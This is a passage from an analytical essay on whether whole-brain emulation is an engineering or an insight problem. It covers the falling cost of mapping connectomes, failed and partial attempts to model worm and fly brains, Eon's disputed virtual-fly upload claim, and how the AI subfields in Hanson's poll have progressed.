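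Instead, Schons budgeted for a five-year project to map mouse brains, with $50 million of microscopes, 1,000 high-end AI chips, staff on $150,000 a year and "minimal" proofreading. Setting up would cost $150 million to $250 million, and each brain another $30 million to $90 million. The first mouse would therefore cost $180 million to $340 million, or about $3 to $5 a neuron. The average falls as the setup cost is spread over more brains, reaching $1 a neuron after four brains with the lowest figures and twenty with the middle figures. With the highest figures it never gets there. So $1 a neuron is roughly the cost of a later mouse at a busy facility, if software has nearly eliminated proofreading, the largest cost. Schons assumed that reduction from the start, so the $1 figure is not a forecast that it will happen.

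### What made tracing cheaper

More microscopes and cheaper storage account for some of the progress. Manufacturers increased the number of beams per microscope from 61 in 2015 to 91, and one group recently matched the speed of new machines with refurbished ones at a tenth of the price. But the largest savings came in tracing, where the methods changed.

In early dense reconstructions, people traced neurons by hand, which took about 11 hours per neuron. At that pace, a fly's 140,000 neurons would have taken about 780 person-years. Automatic segmentation reduced the human work on the first complete fly brain to proofreading, which Mineault reports took 33 person-years. The software came from the deep learning boom. One influential type is the flood-filling network, which starts from a point inside a neuron and repeatedly predicts which neighbouring voxels belong to the same cell. Google's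 *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* (2018) announced the free release of the code and the aim of automating the whole process.

Eight years later, people are still proofreading. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) describes automatic segmentation as exceptionally accurate but says a large map still needs correction before it is free of splits and merges. Researchers have therefore begun to automate the correction too, training models on proofreaders' past decisions. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a model that, on a fly map, could find 90 percent of the joins proofreaders would have made, with 20 percent of the effort. Its automatic joins saved about four person-years of work but raised the completeness of the map's connections by only 1.3 percentage points, which suggests how much effort the last few percent take. *ConnectomeBench2*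 (June 2026) reports a model that matched human accuracy on individual proofreading decisions in mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, but still calls proofreading the rate-limiting step.

The largest reported saving comes from PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google released in 2025. It generates many ways to assemble neuron fragments, and a separate network uses a larger region to check whether each result has a plausible shape for a neuron. In a sample of mouse cortex, it cut the error rate for axons about tenfold. By Schons's figures, a person could then proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, up from about 800. This 84-fold gain is the upper end of the claim, and it compares a result on unusually good images with an earlier estimate for a whole mouse brain, rather than two methods on the same tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues say PATHFINDER would transform the economics of mapping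 "if validated and generalized" to other datasets.

If the figure holds, proofreading a mouse brain falls from 625 million hours to about 7.4 million, which is 3,700 person-years, or a little over six minutes per neuron. At $10 an hour, that would cost about $74 million. In 2026, Google Research found that training its software on artificial neuron shapes as well as real ones cut reconstruction errors by 4.4 percent, and calculated that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the errors, the total before that improvement was about 3,600 person-years, which roughly matches the first estimate. At the PATHFINDER rate, a human brain would still take about nine million person-years. A mouse map no longer needs a breakthrough in proofreading, but a human map needs another improvement at least as large as PATHFINDER's.

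Expansion microscopy addresses a different limit, the resolution of light microscopes. Ordinary light microscopes are cheap and fast, but the physics of light prevents them from resolving anything much smaller than 250 nanometres, and a synapse's finest parts are about a tenth of that size. In 2015 a group led by neuroscientists at MIT reported that they had enlarged the tissue itself by embedding it in a gel like the absorbent material in nappies and adding water. Later versions enlarge tissue about 20 times in each direction. In 2025 researchers used an expansion method called LICONN to trace every neuron in small samples of mouse brain, with an accuracy comparable to that of electron microscopy.

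LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with 80 for the best electron microscopes. But LICONN used a standard microscope, and Zanichelli and colleagues think faster optics could close the gap. Microscopes 56 times as fast already exist, but they do not yet resolve enough detail. The LessWrong post estimates that if microscopes that fast could resolve enough detail, 16,000 of them and one or two thousand laboratory staff could scan a human brain in a year. The swollen brain would fill about 18 cubic metres.

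Expansion also lets researchers detect chemistry that even faster electron microscopes would miss. They can attach glowing labels to chosen proteins, including the receptors that distinguish a working synapse from a silent one. Each additional round of labelling and imaging adds time and cost. Researchers also need to know which proteins matter. If they leave out an important one, they may not be able to go back for it, because preparing the tissue destroys the brain.

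Protein barcoding would make much of the tracing unnecessary. Researchers use viruses to give each neuron a random combination of marker proteins, then read the combination with glowing antibodies. Two fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same cell, even across a missing section. Twenty-five proteins, each present or absent, give 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible barcodes. A human brain would have roughly 2,400 neurons for every barcode, but most neurons that share one would be far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million of 80 billion neurons would connect to another with the same barcode, and position would help tell many of those apart.

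*E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in the mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Using barcodes together with shape made automatic tracing of labelled neurons eight times more accurate. The sample was about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. Getting the barcodes into every cell is harder. A virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that doing better will take "further breakthroughs in delivery". The animal also has to be alive when it receives the virus, so copying a particular person this way would require altering that person's brain cells first.

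### Budgets for a whole mouse brain

No complete mouse connectome exists yet, and the largest public programme is starting with a small part of one. NIH launched BRAIN CONNECTS in 2023 with $150 million for eleven projects. NINDS's *NIH BRAIN Initiative launches projects to develop innovative technologies to map brain* lists several competing electron microscopy methods among them, which suggests that NIH did not think the right method had been settled. Researchers in the Harvard project, which has Google as a partner, plan to map 10 cubic millimetres around the hippocampus. Google Research describes this as 2 to 3 percent of the brain and a test of whether mapping all of it is possible. According to Schons, NIH's wider plan is to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

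Advocates of the newer methods estimate much lower costs than the Wellcome Trust did. In his 2026 essay, Schons describes a way to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere he estimates that the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions and later ones in the tens of millions. Institute for Progress' *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* suggests that a map could soon cost "nearer to $30 million", or about 43 cents a neuron. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio co-wrote it, and his barcoding method is part of the reason for the low figure.

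The Wellcome estimate provides a check on these claims. Dividing its proofreading cost of $7 billion to $21 billion by 84, the most favourable reading of PATHFINDER, leaves $83 million to $250 million. Adding its figure for imaging with electron microscopes brings the total to roughly $280 million to $550 million. A total of $30 million therefore depends on expansion and barcoding working across a whole brain, which nobody has shown. Several hundred million dollars is a reasonable guess for a first map using methods already tested on a small scale.

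Even that much money may be hard to find. BRAIN CONNECTS belongs to the US government's BRAIN Initiative, which had grown into a $680 million programme by 2023. The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers dream big amid shifts in leadership, funding* reports that the initiative's budget for fiscal 2025 was $321 million. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the work as much as people might hope, because chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be fixed, stained and cut. To estimate the cost of the first map of a human brain, he simply multiplies the mouse figures by about a thousand, which gives around $100 billion.

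### Whether inventions like these count as engineering

So the gains required new ideas as well as scale. Tracing became affordable because networks learned to recognise cell boundaries and neuron shapes, not because more people were hired to do what White and Brenner's team did. Expansion microscopy came from the unexpected idea of enlarging the specimen instead of improving the microscope. No one planning a brain-mapping project in 1990 could have scheduled that idea. Mapping a mammal's brain affordably was therefore an insight problem for most of the last forty years, by the strict test of whether a project needs ideas that nobody yet has.

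Supporters of emulation can answer that this test is too strict, because engineering normally produces inventions of this kind. Moore's law, Armstrong and Sotala's best example of predictable progress, depended on a long series of them. On this view, no single invention was indispensable, because a slow and expensive method already worked and each invention replaced one of its steps with a cheaper one. If PATHFINDER fails to generalise, barcoding may succeed, and if both fail, a rich enough funder could still pay proofreaders. Zanichelli and colleagues take this view of the human brain when they describe mapping it as "a massive engineering and logistics undertaking".

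This is a good answer for the mouse. Even at Wellcome's 2023 prices, a mouse map would have cost about as much as a few large scientific projects, so it was already possible, and the inventions lowered its cost and brought it closer. The answer is weaker for the human brain. At the present rodent price, a human map would cost $86 trillion, which nobody could ever afford. Mapping a human brain therefore depends on further inventions, although there are several promising places to look for them.

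The answer also applies to designed AI. The transformer did a job that LSTMs could already do, but with far less computing power. If flood-filling networks count as normal engineering, it is hard to see why the transformer should count as an insight. Supporters could point to a real difference in 1986, when brain mappers had a method that worked on a worm and AI researchers had nothing comparable. That difference disappeared once AI developers had a method that improved reliably with scale. They have also measured how reliably it improves. For automated proofreading, Zanichelli and colleagues list measuring how accuracy grows with training data and model size as a project that somebody should carry out.

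A more awkward problem for the contrast between the two routes is that brain mapping got its most important tools from designed AI. Schons describes a long pause after the worm map, until faster processors and better image recognition arrived in the 2010s. The model in *ConnectomeBench2* that matches human proofreaders is a transformer adapted to images. If nobody could have scheduled the ideas behind deep learning, the brain maps that depended on them couldn't have been scheduled either.

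Cost forecasts have been correspondingly poor. Schons recalls that emulating a brain struck him as absurd in 2023, when he saw what Wellcome expected a mouse map to cost. Two years later, one piece of software had cut the main expense 84-fold, and with it most of the expected cost, at least on paper. The surprise favoured emulation, but it also suggests that nobody knows how to forecast the cost of such a project.

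## Whether a wiring diagram can be turned into a working brain model

After mapping a brain, researchers still have to turn the map into a program that behaves like the animal. Nobody has done this faithfully even for the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, forty years after White and Brenner's team published its map in 1986. The worm should be the easiest case, since it is a millimetre long and has only 302 neurons. Scanning has not held researchers back, and neither has computing power, since an ordinary home computer can run a model of all the worm's neurons.

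### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2005 project that simulated the worm's movements but had to use machine learning to guess the properties of its cells. OpenWorm, an open-source community project that began in 2011, built a physical model of the body and a nervous system to control it. The simulated worm crawls, but in the version its developers described in 2018, signals ran only from the neurons to the body, so the nervous system got no feedback from the body. Researchers had also measured few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that let electric charge into and out of a cell, so the project borrowed values from related channels in other species.

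BAAIWorm, from 2024, is more detailed. It models 136 of the worm's neurons with 14 types of ion channel and puts them in a body that has 96 muscles and senses its surroundings. The model reproduces the zigzag path that a worm takes towards an attractive chemical. However, its developers checked the cell models against electrical recordings for only five neurons. They used an optimisation program to choose synapse properties that made the overall activity match recordings, without strictly limiting it to the neurotransmitters that each cell is known to use. The model may therefore get one behaviour right for the wrong reasons, which would make it a simulation.

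All these projects had the wiring but had to guess much of the rest. A connectome doesn't give the strength or timing of synapses, and the worm's often doesn't show whether a neuron excites or inhibits its partner. Gene activity gives some clues, but they can mislead. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but its overall effect is excitatory because it also releases another.

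The map also lacks the cells' electrical properties, which are unusual in the worm. The voltage in most of its neurons probably rises and falls gradually rather than in spikes, and a modeller needs to know how each neuron's voltage responds to a given input.

Some signals don't pass through synapses. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the tissue and act on any cell with a matching receptor. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

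There may not be a single wiring diagram to model. The 1986 map combined sections from five animals. Later maps of individual worms show that as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. The worms still behave much alike, so either many of these differences don't matter or other differences compensate for them.

### What happens when researchers stimulate the neurons one by one

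Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly tested how well the wiring predicts the flow of signals. They bred worms in which every neuron carried one protein that let light activate it and another that glowed when the neuron was active. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 percent, passed their strict statistical test for a connection.

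They then built a model from the connectome, using synapse counts for the strengths of the connections, gene activity for their signs, and standard assumptions about how fast cells respond. Pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to have larger responses. But across all pairs the fit was so poor that R² was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

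The mismatch may arise because synapse counts are a poor guide to strength, so Randi and colleagues adjusted the strength and sign of every wired connection to fit their measurements as closely as possible, without adding any connections missing from the map. The agreement improved but stayed poor. At least in a model of this kind, knowing the strength of every synapse would not have been enough to reproduce the measurements.

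Part of the remaining gap came from signals outside the synapses. The researchers repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides in the normal way. The wiring predicted these worms' responses somewhat better, though still badly. In the mutants, 53 pairs of neurons lacked a connection that was present in ordinary worms.

The neuron RID has only a few weak synapses onto other cells. When the researchers stimulated it, three types of neuron responded strongly, which would not be expected from the wiring. In the mutants those responses shrank or disappeared. Some signals of this kind took less than a second, so modellers can't treat them as a slow background influence on the worm.

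The experiment has limits. The engineered worms crawled at about 0.02 millimetres per second under the experiment's conditions, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their brains may also have worked differently. Randi and colleagues note that wrong assumptions in their wiring-based model, such as about timing, would also have made the wiring look less informative than it is. They add that signalling by drifting molecules may work especially well in a very small animal, because the molecules would take longer to cross a large brain. So although the worm has very little wiring, it could be an unusually bad case for modelling a brain from its wiring diagram.

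Their last result is more encouraging for emulation. They built a second model from the measured responses, so they didn't have to guess at strengths, signs or hidden chemical signals, and used it to predict which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms. Its predictions were better than those from the synapse counts or the model based on wiring. Much of what the connectome leaves out therefore seems to be measurable.

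### The plan to measure everything

In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) propose to do that measuring systematically. They want to measure the input-output function of every neuron, the rule that determines its activity from the activity of all the cells that influence it. They would then simulate a worm from these rules, as engineers simulate a microprocessor from the known behaviour of its transistors.

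To learn the rules, experimenters have to stimulate neurons as well as observe them, because when two neurons are often active together, one may drive the other or a third may drive both. In the proposed design, each neuron in an engineered worm has a 1 in 150 chance of being sensitive to light, which gives about two such neurons per animal. Small channels carry the worms to a microscope, ten at a time, and software identifies each cell by its colour and position. One machine could process about 50,000 worms a year. By the proposal's estimate, this is enough to test all of the roughly 90,000 pairwise stimulations.

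Any one neuron would be sensitive in about 330 of the 50,000 worms, which is plenty. But any particular two would be sensitive together in only 1 worm out of 22,500, or about twice a year, and any particular three would almost never be sensitive in the same worm. If a cell's response depends on complicated combinations of inputs, the researchers would need many more machines or a good way to predict the combinations they had not tried. A bigger budget would reduce this difficulty.

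A more serious omission is learning. Haspel and colleagues want the finished model to move, feed, lay eggs and respond to its surroundings, but they leave out behaviour that takes longer than a recording of a few minutes. A worm can learn to avoid a smell it associates with harm. A model of fixed input-output functions would reproduce the worm as it was when measured but would never learn.

The proposal is also the fullest version of the supporters' answer to the worm's forty years. The authors say of OpenWorm that it took a massive step in the right direction without anyone running the experiments it needed, and conclude that "Data was the limiting factor all along." Two of them repeated the argument two years later. Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, say that existing datasets are too small to build a model of the whole worm, and that researchers took the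 wiring, the gene activity and the recordings from different animals, which makes them hard to combine. They want several kinds of experiment on the same worm, repeated over many worms. (Edward Boyden helped develop some of the tools that they recommend, so he is not a neutral judge.)

There is good evidence that the worm was neglected in this respect. Researchers could not switch worm neurons on with light until 2005. Electrical recording requires cutting through the worm's tough skin, and reaches only one or a few cells at a time in an animal that can't move. Fluorescent recording works in a moving worm, but software loses track of the cells because the body constantly bends. In one of the best datasets, from 2023, researchers recorded about 150 head neurons in each of roughly 60 worms, for 16 minutes per worm at fewer than two images a second. Nobody has yet published a large set of recordings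 covering 90 percent of the neurons.

There were also few people to do the work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation of any kind. Many laboratories study the worm, but they usually ask narrow questions about one gene or one cell, and none has all the skills a full model requires.

The failure to emulate the worm is weak evidence of a missing idea and stronger evidence against the assumption that mapping the connectome is most of the work. Supporters of brain emulation reply that the worm's wiring was the easy part and that almost nobody collected the other data an emulation needs. Those data are also missing for every larger animal.

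According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Simeon and colleagues took a different approach. They trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict each worm's future brain activity from its past, without building in any biology. The predictions held up for 20 to 30 steps of about 0.7 seconds each. For the type of network that benefited most from extra data, each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57. If that continued, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take around 8,400 worms. This is a scaling law like those for language models, and 8,400 worms is modest beside 50,000 a year. But a network can predict activity this way without sharing any of the worm's internal causes, and two minutes is a tiny part of a worm's life.

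### How many recordings it takes to fill the gaps

Measuring every neuron, as Haspel and colleagues suggest, is possible only in very small animals. In larger animals, a connectome's usefulness depends on how much the wiring narrows down the possible models and how many recordings it would take to choose among those that remain.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this mathematically in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They used an artificial "teacher" network to represent the real brain and a "student" network with exactly the same connections. The properties of the student's individual neurons and synapses were unknown, as they are to someone who has only a connectome. The researchers then trained the student to reproduce the teacher's activity and checked whether it behaved the same way.

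In the talk *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran says that the connectome, or wiring diagram, is often not enough to determine a network's activity, even when the network performs a specific task. Two brains could therefore share every connection and still do different things. But if a model with the same wiring must also match recordings from a small subset of the original network's neurons, the ambiguity goes away, and the model correctly predicts the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

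The number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity, which is the number of independent patterns that combine to make up everything the network does, and not on the number of neurons. If 10,000 neurons rise and fall in mixtures of only 20 patterns, recording a few dozen well-chosen neurons may be enough to determine what the whole network does. A network ten times larger with the same 20 patterns would need no more. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also tested the theory on two fly circuits.

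This is probably the most encouraging theoretical result for emulation so far, because it suggests that recordings from a small part of a large brain could be enough. The result depends heavily on knowing the wiring. Without it, modellers who record only part of a circuit can match their recordings and still get the mechanism wrong.

But the result assumes that the teacher and the student obey the same kind of equation, so it applies when a modeller has the right form of model and lacks only the numbers to put in it. It also assumes that the two have the same connections, whereas in the worm, fast signals pass between cells that share no synapse. And few recordings are enough only if the dimensionality is low. It may be low for a fly walking in a straight line, but nobody knows what it is for everything a person can think or remember.

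### What the fly's wiring predicts

The adult fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, and most of the recent progress has come from it. In 2024, the year in which researchers published the connectome of an entire fly brain, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a running model. They used one of the simplest models of a neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. The voltage V_i of neuron i follows the equation

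τ dV_i/dt = −(V_i − V_rest) + w Σ_j A_ij s_j(t).

The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards its resting value V_rest over a typical time τ. The second term adds up the inputs. A_ij is the signed synapse count from the connectome, s_j(t) is a brief signal that follows each spike of neuron j, and w converts synapse counts into voltage. When V_i reaches a threshold, neuron i spikes and its voltage returns to rest.

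Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds and the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest. A steady input that would eventually raise the voltage by 5 millivolts never makes the neuron fire. An input that would eventually raise it by 10 millivolts brings the voltage to the threshold in 20 × ln(10/3) milliseconds, or about 24 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 40 times a second.

Shiu and colleagues used the same τ, threshold and w for all of the roughly 140,000 neurons. The neurons differed only in their wiring and their neurotransmitters, which software inferred from microscope images. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the others that began to fire matched neurons that respond to taste in living flies or that flies need to start feeding. They also used the model to predict which neurons would make a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, and tested the predictions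 by activating those neurons in real flies with light. The model also did well on the circuit for cleaning the antennae.

This was a surprising success for such a crude model, especially after the worm. But feeding and grooming may have suited the model because they depend on fairly direct paths from sensory neurons to motor neurons. The tests also mostly measured which cells become active, not exactly when or how much. The equation keeps every neuron silent until something stimulates it, whereas a living brain is always active. The model treats each neuron as a single point, so an input at the tip of a distant branch counts the same as one next to the cell body. It also leaves out hormones, hunger and learning.

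In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) dealt with the missing values differently. They built a network of 64 types of visual neuron from the connectome, then used deep learning to adjust the unknown properties of the cells and synapses until the network could detect motion in moving images. They did not fit it to recordings of neurons. When they compared each cell type with measurements in living flies, the model agreed with the results of 26 studies. It also predicted that the cell type TmY3 might detect motion, which nobody had tested at the time.

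The method works because the modellers knew what the circuit was for. Decades of research had shown that this part of the fly's brain detects motion, and knowing this replaced a great many recordings. But emulation is supposed to need very little of this kind of functional understanding. For most of the brain, nobody can define the task so clearly. For example, there is no agreed measure of success for the circuits that hold a person's memories of school, so a computer could not adjust a model of them this way.

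The Carboncopies Foundation points out that the visual model doesn't describe any particular fly either. It repeats a template that the researchers derived from many copies of the same circuit. This is reasonable for the fly's eye, which consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns, but it would lose the individual differences that matter in emulating a particular brain.

Biologists have also made successful predictions just by studying the wiring diagram. Kyllmann and Keesey review several cases in *Connectomes* (2026). One concerns two kinds of neuron in the fly's visual system, each of which inhibits the pathway that activates the other. From this wiring, researchers guessed that the neurons act as a switch between two streams of information about fly-sized objects, controlled by the fly's aggressive state. Experiments with light-activated neurons then showed that aggressive behaviour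 did depend on the switch. The wiring clearly contained a lot of information about its function, but only people who understood circuits could extract it.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a similar example from a larval zebrafish, a model of about 3,000 brainstem neurons in a circuit that holds the eyes steady. The model used very simple equations, with synapse counts as the connection strengths. The wiring came from one fish, and the researchers tested the model against recordings from 20 others. It correctly predicted how strongly each population of neurons responds to the position of the eyes.

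These successes don't really conflict with the worm's failure. Randi and colleagues tested whether the wiring could be used to predict the size of the response between every pair of neurons, which is much harder than predicting which neurons take part in feeding. The fly and fish models also covered well-studied circuits with known functions, while the worm experiment covered nearly a whole head. Running the worm experiment on a fly would be very informative, but as Haspel and colleagues note, researchers can't yet record all of a fly's neurons while knowing which is which.

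### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems connected the model by Shiu and colleagues to a virtual body. Shiu was one of the five people who did the work. Academic researchers created the body, called NeuroMechFly, and based its shape on X-ray scans of a real fly. It has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator that calculates forces and contact with the ground.

Eon Systems describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches sugar with a leg, for example, or dust lands on its antenna, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. The program reads the activity of a few chosen neurons and converts it into instructions for the body. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next. The company concedes that the interval may be too long for some behaviours.

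Most of the difficulty is in reading the brain's output. In a real fly, more than 1,000 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and they often work in groups. Eon used a handful. Two types, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering; another sets the forward speed; a small group makes the fly clean its antennae; and a motor neuron called MN9 triggers feeding. Eon's staff also decided by hand how strongly a given firing rate should turn the fly or speed it up.

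These signals go to controllers that other programs had already trained to move like a fly. Eon compares its chosen neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which an observer can use to predict much of where the car will go without modeling the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also shows how little of the fly's movement comes from the connectome. Eon's fly has none of the thousands of nerve cord neurons that a real fly uses to coordinate its six legs.

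The visual system contributes even less. In the company's video, a cloud of points lights up beside the walking fly. Eon feeds activity from Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model into the brain model, but calls it "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

The Carboncopies Foundation argues that a body of this kind can hide the brain model's mistakes. A controller that can already keep its balance will turn a badly timed or even random signal into a plausible step. The virtual world may hide mistakes too. The fly meets one thing at a time, dust and then food, so there may be only one sensible action at each moment, and a viewer can't tell whether the brain model is choosing between options. Brunton's worm-driven fly exposed the same weakness.

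Andregg announced that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly, and Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes Andregg calling it "a real uploaded animal". That claim is very hard to reconcile with Eon's own account, which lists internal state, learning and hormonal changes as largely missing. A living fly reacts to sugar differently when it is hungry, has just eaten or is about to lay eggs, and Eon's fly does not.

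Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, was one of the sharpest critics, though he hopes uploading will work and was a private adviser to Eon. He said the company ignored his most important advice, which was not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence". He later accused Eon of trying to steal a victory from the scientists who will one day really upload a brain. Hanson, another adviser, reposted Hayworth's first comment. Sandberg was more positive and said it would be exciting to see what worked and what didn't, since both would be informative.

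Andregg answered that uploading comes in levels. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replies that in that case Shiu and colleagues had already produced a partial upload in 2024, before Eon, and so has anyone who puts real wiring into a model. That seems right. Brain models can be more or less faithful, but Eon connected an existing brain model to an existing body, which did not make the brain model more faithful.

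Even Andregg, who heads the company that promises an engineering sprint, puts the modelling of neurons in a different category from the rest of the work. When someone asked him how long it would take to map and model a human brain, he said that the scanning and tracing were a massive challenge but "a known engineering problem", and that "the biggest uncertainty is the neuron modeling part."

### A map that includes the nerve cord

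Eon had to choose its output neurons by hand partly because its connectome stopped at the neck. The map of a male fly that Januszewski and Jain presented in September 2026 covers both the brain and the nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons, some 33,000 of them in the cord. Modellers can now follow a signal from the eye through the brain to the neurons that drive the leg muscles, without joining maps of different flies. In principle they could remove the trained walking controllers and test whether the wiring makes the legs move properly.

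This would be a much harder test than Eon's, because errors in the brain model would make the virtual fly fall over. A proper test would use the model to predict how particular neurons and muscles behave in situations the modellers had not used to adjust it, then compare the predictions with living flies. The games that hobbyists soon had their virtual flies playing did not test the model in this way.

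But the new map lacks the same values as other connectomes, and it doesn't include the body. Andregg wants to scan the brain and body of the same fly, so that modellers can trace each motor neuron to its muscle instead of guessing. That would be a larger version of a job people already know how to do.

### Missing data or missing theory

It is unclear why inferring function from structure remains what Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved challenge. If the cause is a shortage of data, emulation is still roughly the engineering problem its supporters describe, because people can pay for more data. If the cause is a shortage of theory, emulation also requires new ideas and loses most of its supposed advantage over designed AI.

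For the worm, the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of data. Researchers have methods to measure what is known to be missing, the measurements by Randi and colleagues improved predictions, and there is a detailed plan for getting the rest. The same is partly true of larval zebrafish and flies. Even so, Haspel and colleagues say it remains "an open and hotly debated question" whether theories can supply the missing parameters, and they propose to measure them so that they don't have to depend on the answer.

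That solution is not available for a human brain. Machines can spend years imaging a preserved brain, but researchers can record activity only from a living one, through tissue that scatters light and that electrodes damage. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or between 1 and 2 percent of the brain. Recordings of single neurons in people come only from hospital patients and cover tiny regions. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this imbalance to last for the foreseeable future, so researchers will have complete maps of brains whose activity they have barely sampled.

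One proposal is to use small animals to learn a general rule for predicting function from structure. Researchers would record the neural activity of a worm, fish or fly, map the same animal's wiring and important molecules, and work out which visible features go with which electrical behaviour. They would then apply the rule to larger brains in which they can see the features but can't record the behaviour.

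Nobody may need to understand this translation, because a neural network might learn it from enough examples, much as AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins. The problem could then be solved with money. But AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of known structures, and no comparable collection of neurons exists. A rule learned from one species might also fail in another, since most worm neurons don't spike and most human ones do. Carrying the rule over may be hard even between animals of the same species. In a single early attempt to predict the brain activity of one larval zebrafish, first training the network on two other fish did not help.

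If a theory is missing, it seems most likely to be a theory of learning. A faithful copy of a person has to form new memories, so the model must include the rules by which synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish. A scan captures one moment and contains no direct record of those rules. Recordings that last minutes or hours can't show changes that take weeks, and in every species the longest recordings are at least a hundred times shorter than the animal's life. Researchers know several rules for particular synapses, but they don't know which rules a whole brain uses or how those rules work together. More experiments may gradually reveal this, or it may take a new idea about how brains learn.

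An experiment now under way should help to distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons, most of the brain, in a single larval zebrafish for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other visual stimuli. They are now mapping the same fish's wiring, and in September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected them to release the map in about a year. Modellers will then be able to test how much the wiring improves their predictions of activity they didn't use to fit the models. If the improvement is large and grows as they add molecular data and more fish, the models probably lacked data. If the models still fail when modellers have nearly everything that anyone knows how to measure, a lack of money is unlikely to be the reason.

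## How the polled AI subfields have fared since

Most of the dates implied by Hanson's poll are centuries away, but we can already check whether the fields are on course for them. Melanie Mitchell told Hanson in 2012 that analogical reasoning had covered 5 percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years. At that rate, it would have covered 8.5 percent by 2026 and would reach human ability in 2392. Claire Cardie's 20 percent for language would have become 33 percent by 2026. If machines now do most of what people do in these fields, the linear extrapolation was wrong.

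### The scorecard

Hanson wanted people to judge a field as researchers had conceived of it twenty years earlier, so "analogical reasoning" in this table means the kind of problem people studied in 1992.

| Field | Who answered | Human level by | Share of distance expected by 2026 | Position in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Faltings, Kautz | Already passed | Over 100% | Far beyond people |
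| Language | Cardie | 2093 | 33% | At or above typical human level on most tasks |
| Knowledge representation | Shanahan | 2192 | 17% | Models write and use their own symbolic rules; reliability unknown |
| Probability in AI | UAI group | 2192–2392 | 8.5–17% | No agreed human comparison |
| Constraint reasoning | Rossi | 2195 | 16% | Depends on what she included |
| Language | Kautz | 2196 | 15% | As for Cardie |
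| Analogical reasoning | Mitchell | 2392 | 8.5% | Above average human scores on standard puzzles; transfer less certain |
| Early vision in humans | Meese | 2394 | 8% | Not a measure of machines |
| Big data analysis | Kelley | 2395 | 8% | No agreed human comparison |
| No particular subfield | Boden | 2395 | 8% | Too general to score |
| Robotics | Legault | 2396 | 7.5% | Well behind people at household tasks |
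| Computer-assisted training | Hall | After 3993 | Under 1.7% | Level with human teaching in short trials |
| Robotic grasping | Dollar | After 3994 | Under 1.6% | Behind people, especially on long tasks |
| Explanations people can understand | Husfeldt | After 5997 | Under 0.8% | Easy to read, often incomplete |

Faltings and Kautz described something that had already happened and is still true. For example, programs that schedule airline crews handle far more constraints than a person could. We can't judge the accuracy of Rossi's much lower figure for constraint reasoning without knowing which abilities she had in mind.

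### Analogies and abstract puzzles

In 1992 Mitchell was working on letter puzzles, such as what ijk should change to if abc changes to abd. She and Douglas Hofstadter had built a program called Copycat to solve them. Nine years after she answered Hanson, she still thought neural networks were very bad at transferring what they had learned to a new kind of situation, as she told Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021).

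Language models soon began to solve such puzzles, but they might have been repeating patterns from their training data. Martha Lewis and Mitchell tested this by scrambling the alphabet. People did about as well as before, while three of OpenAI's GPT models did much worse.

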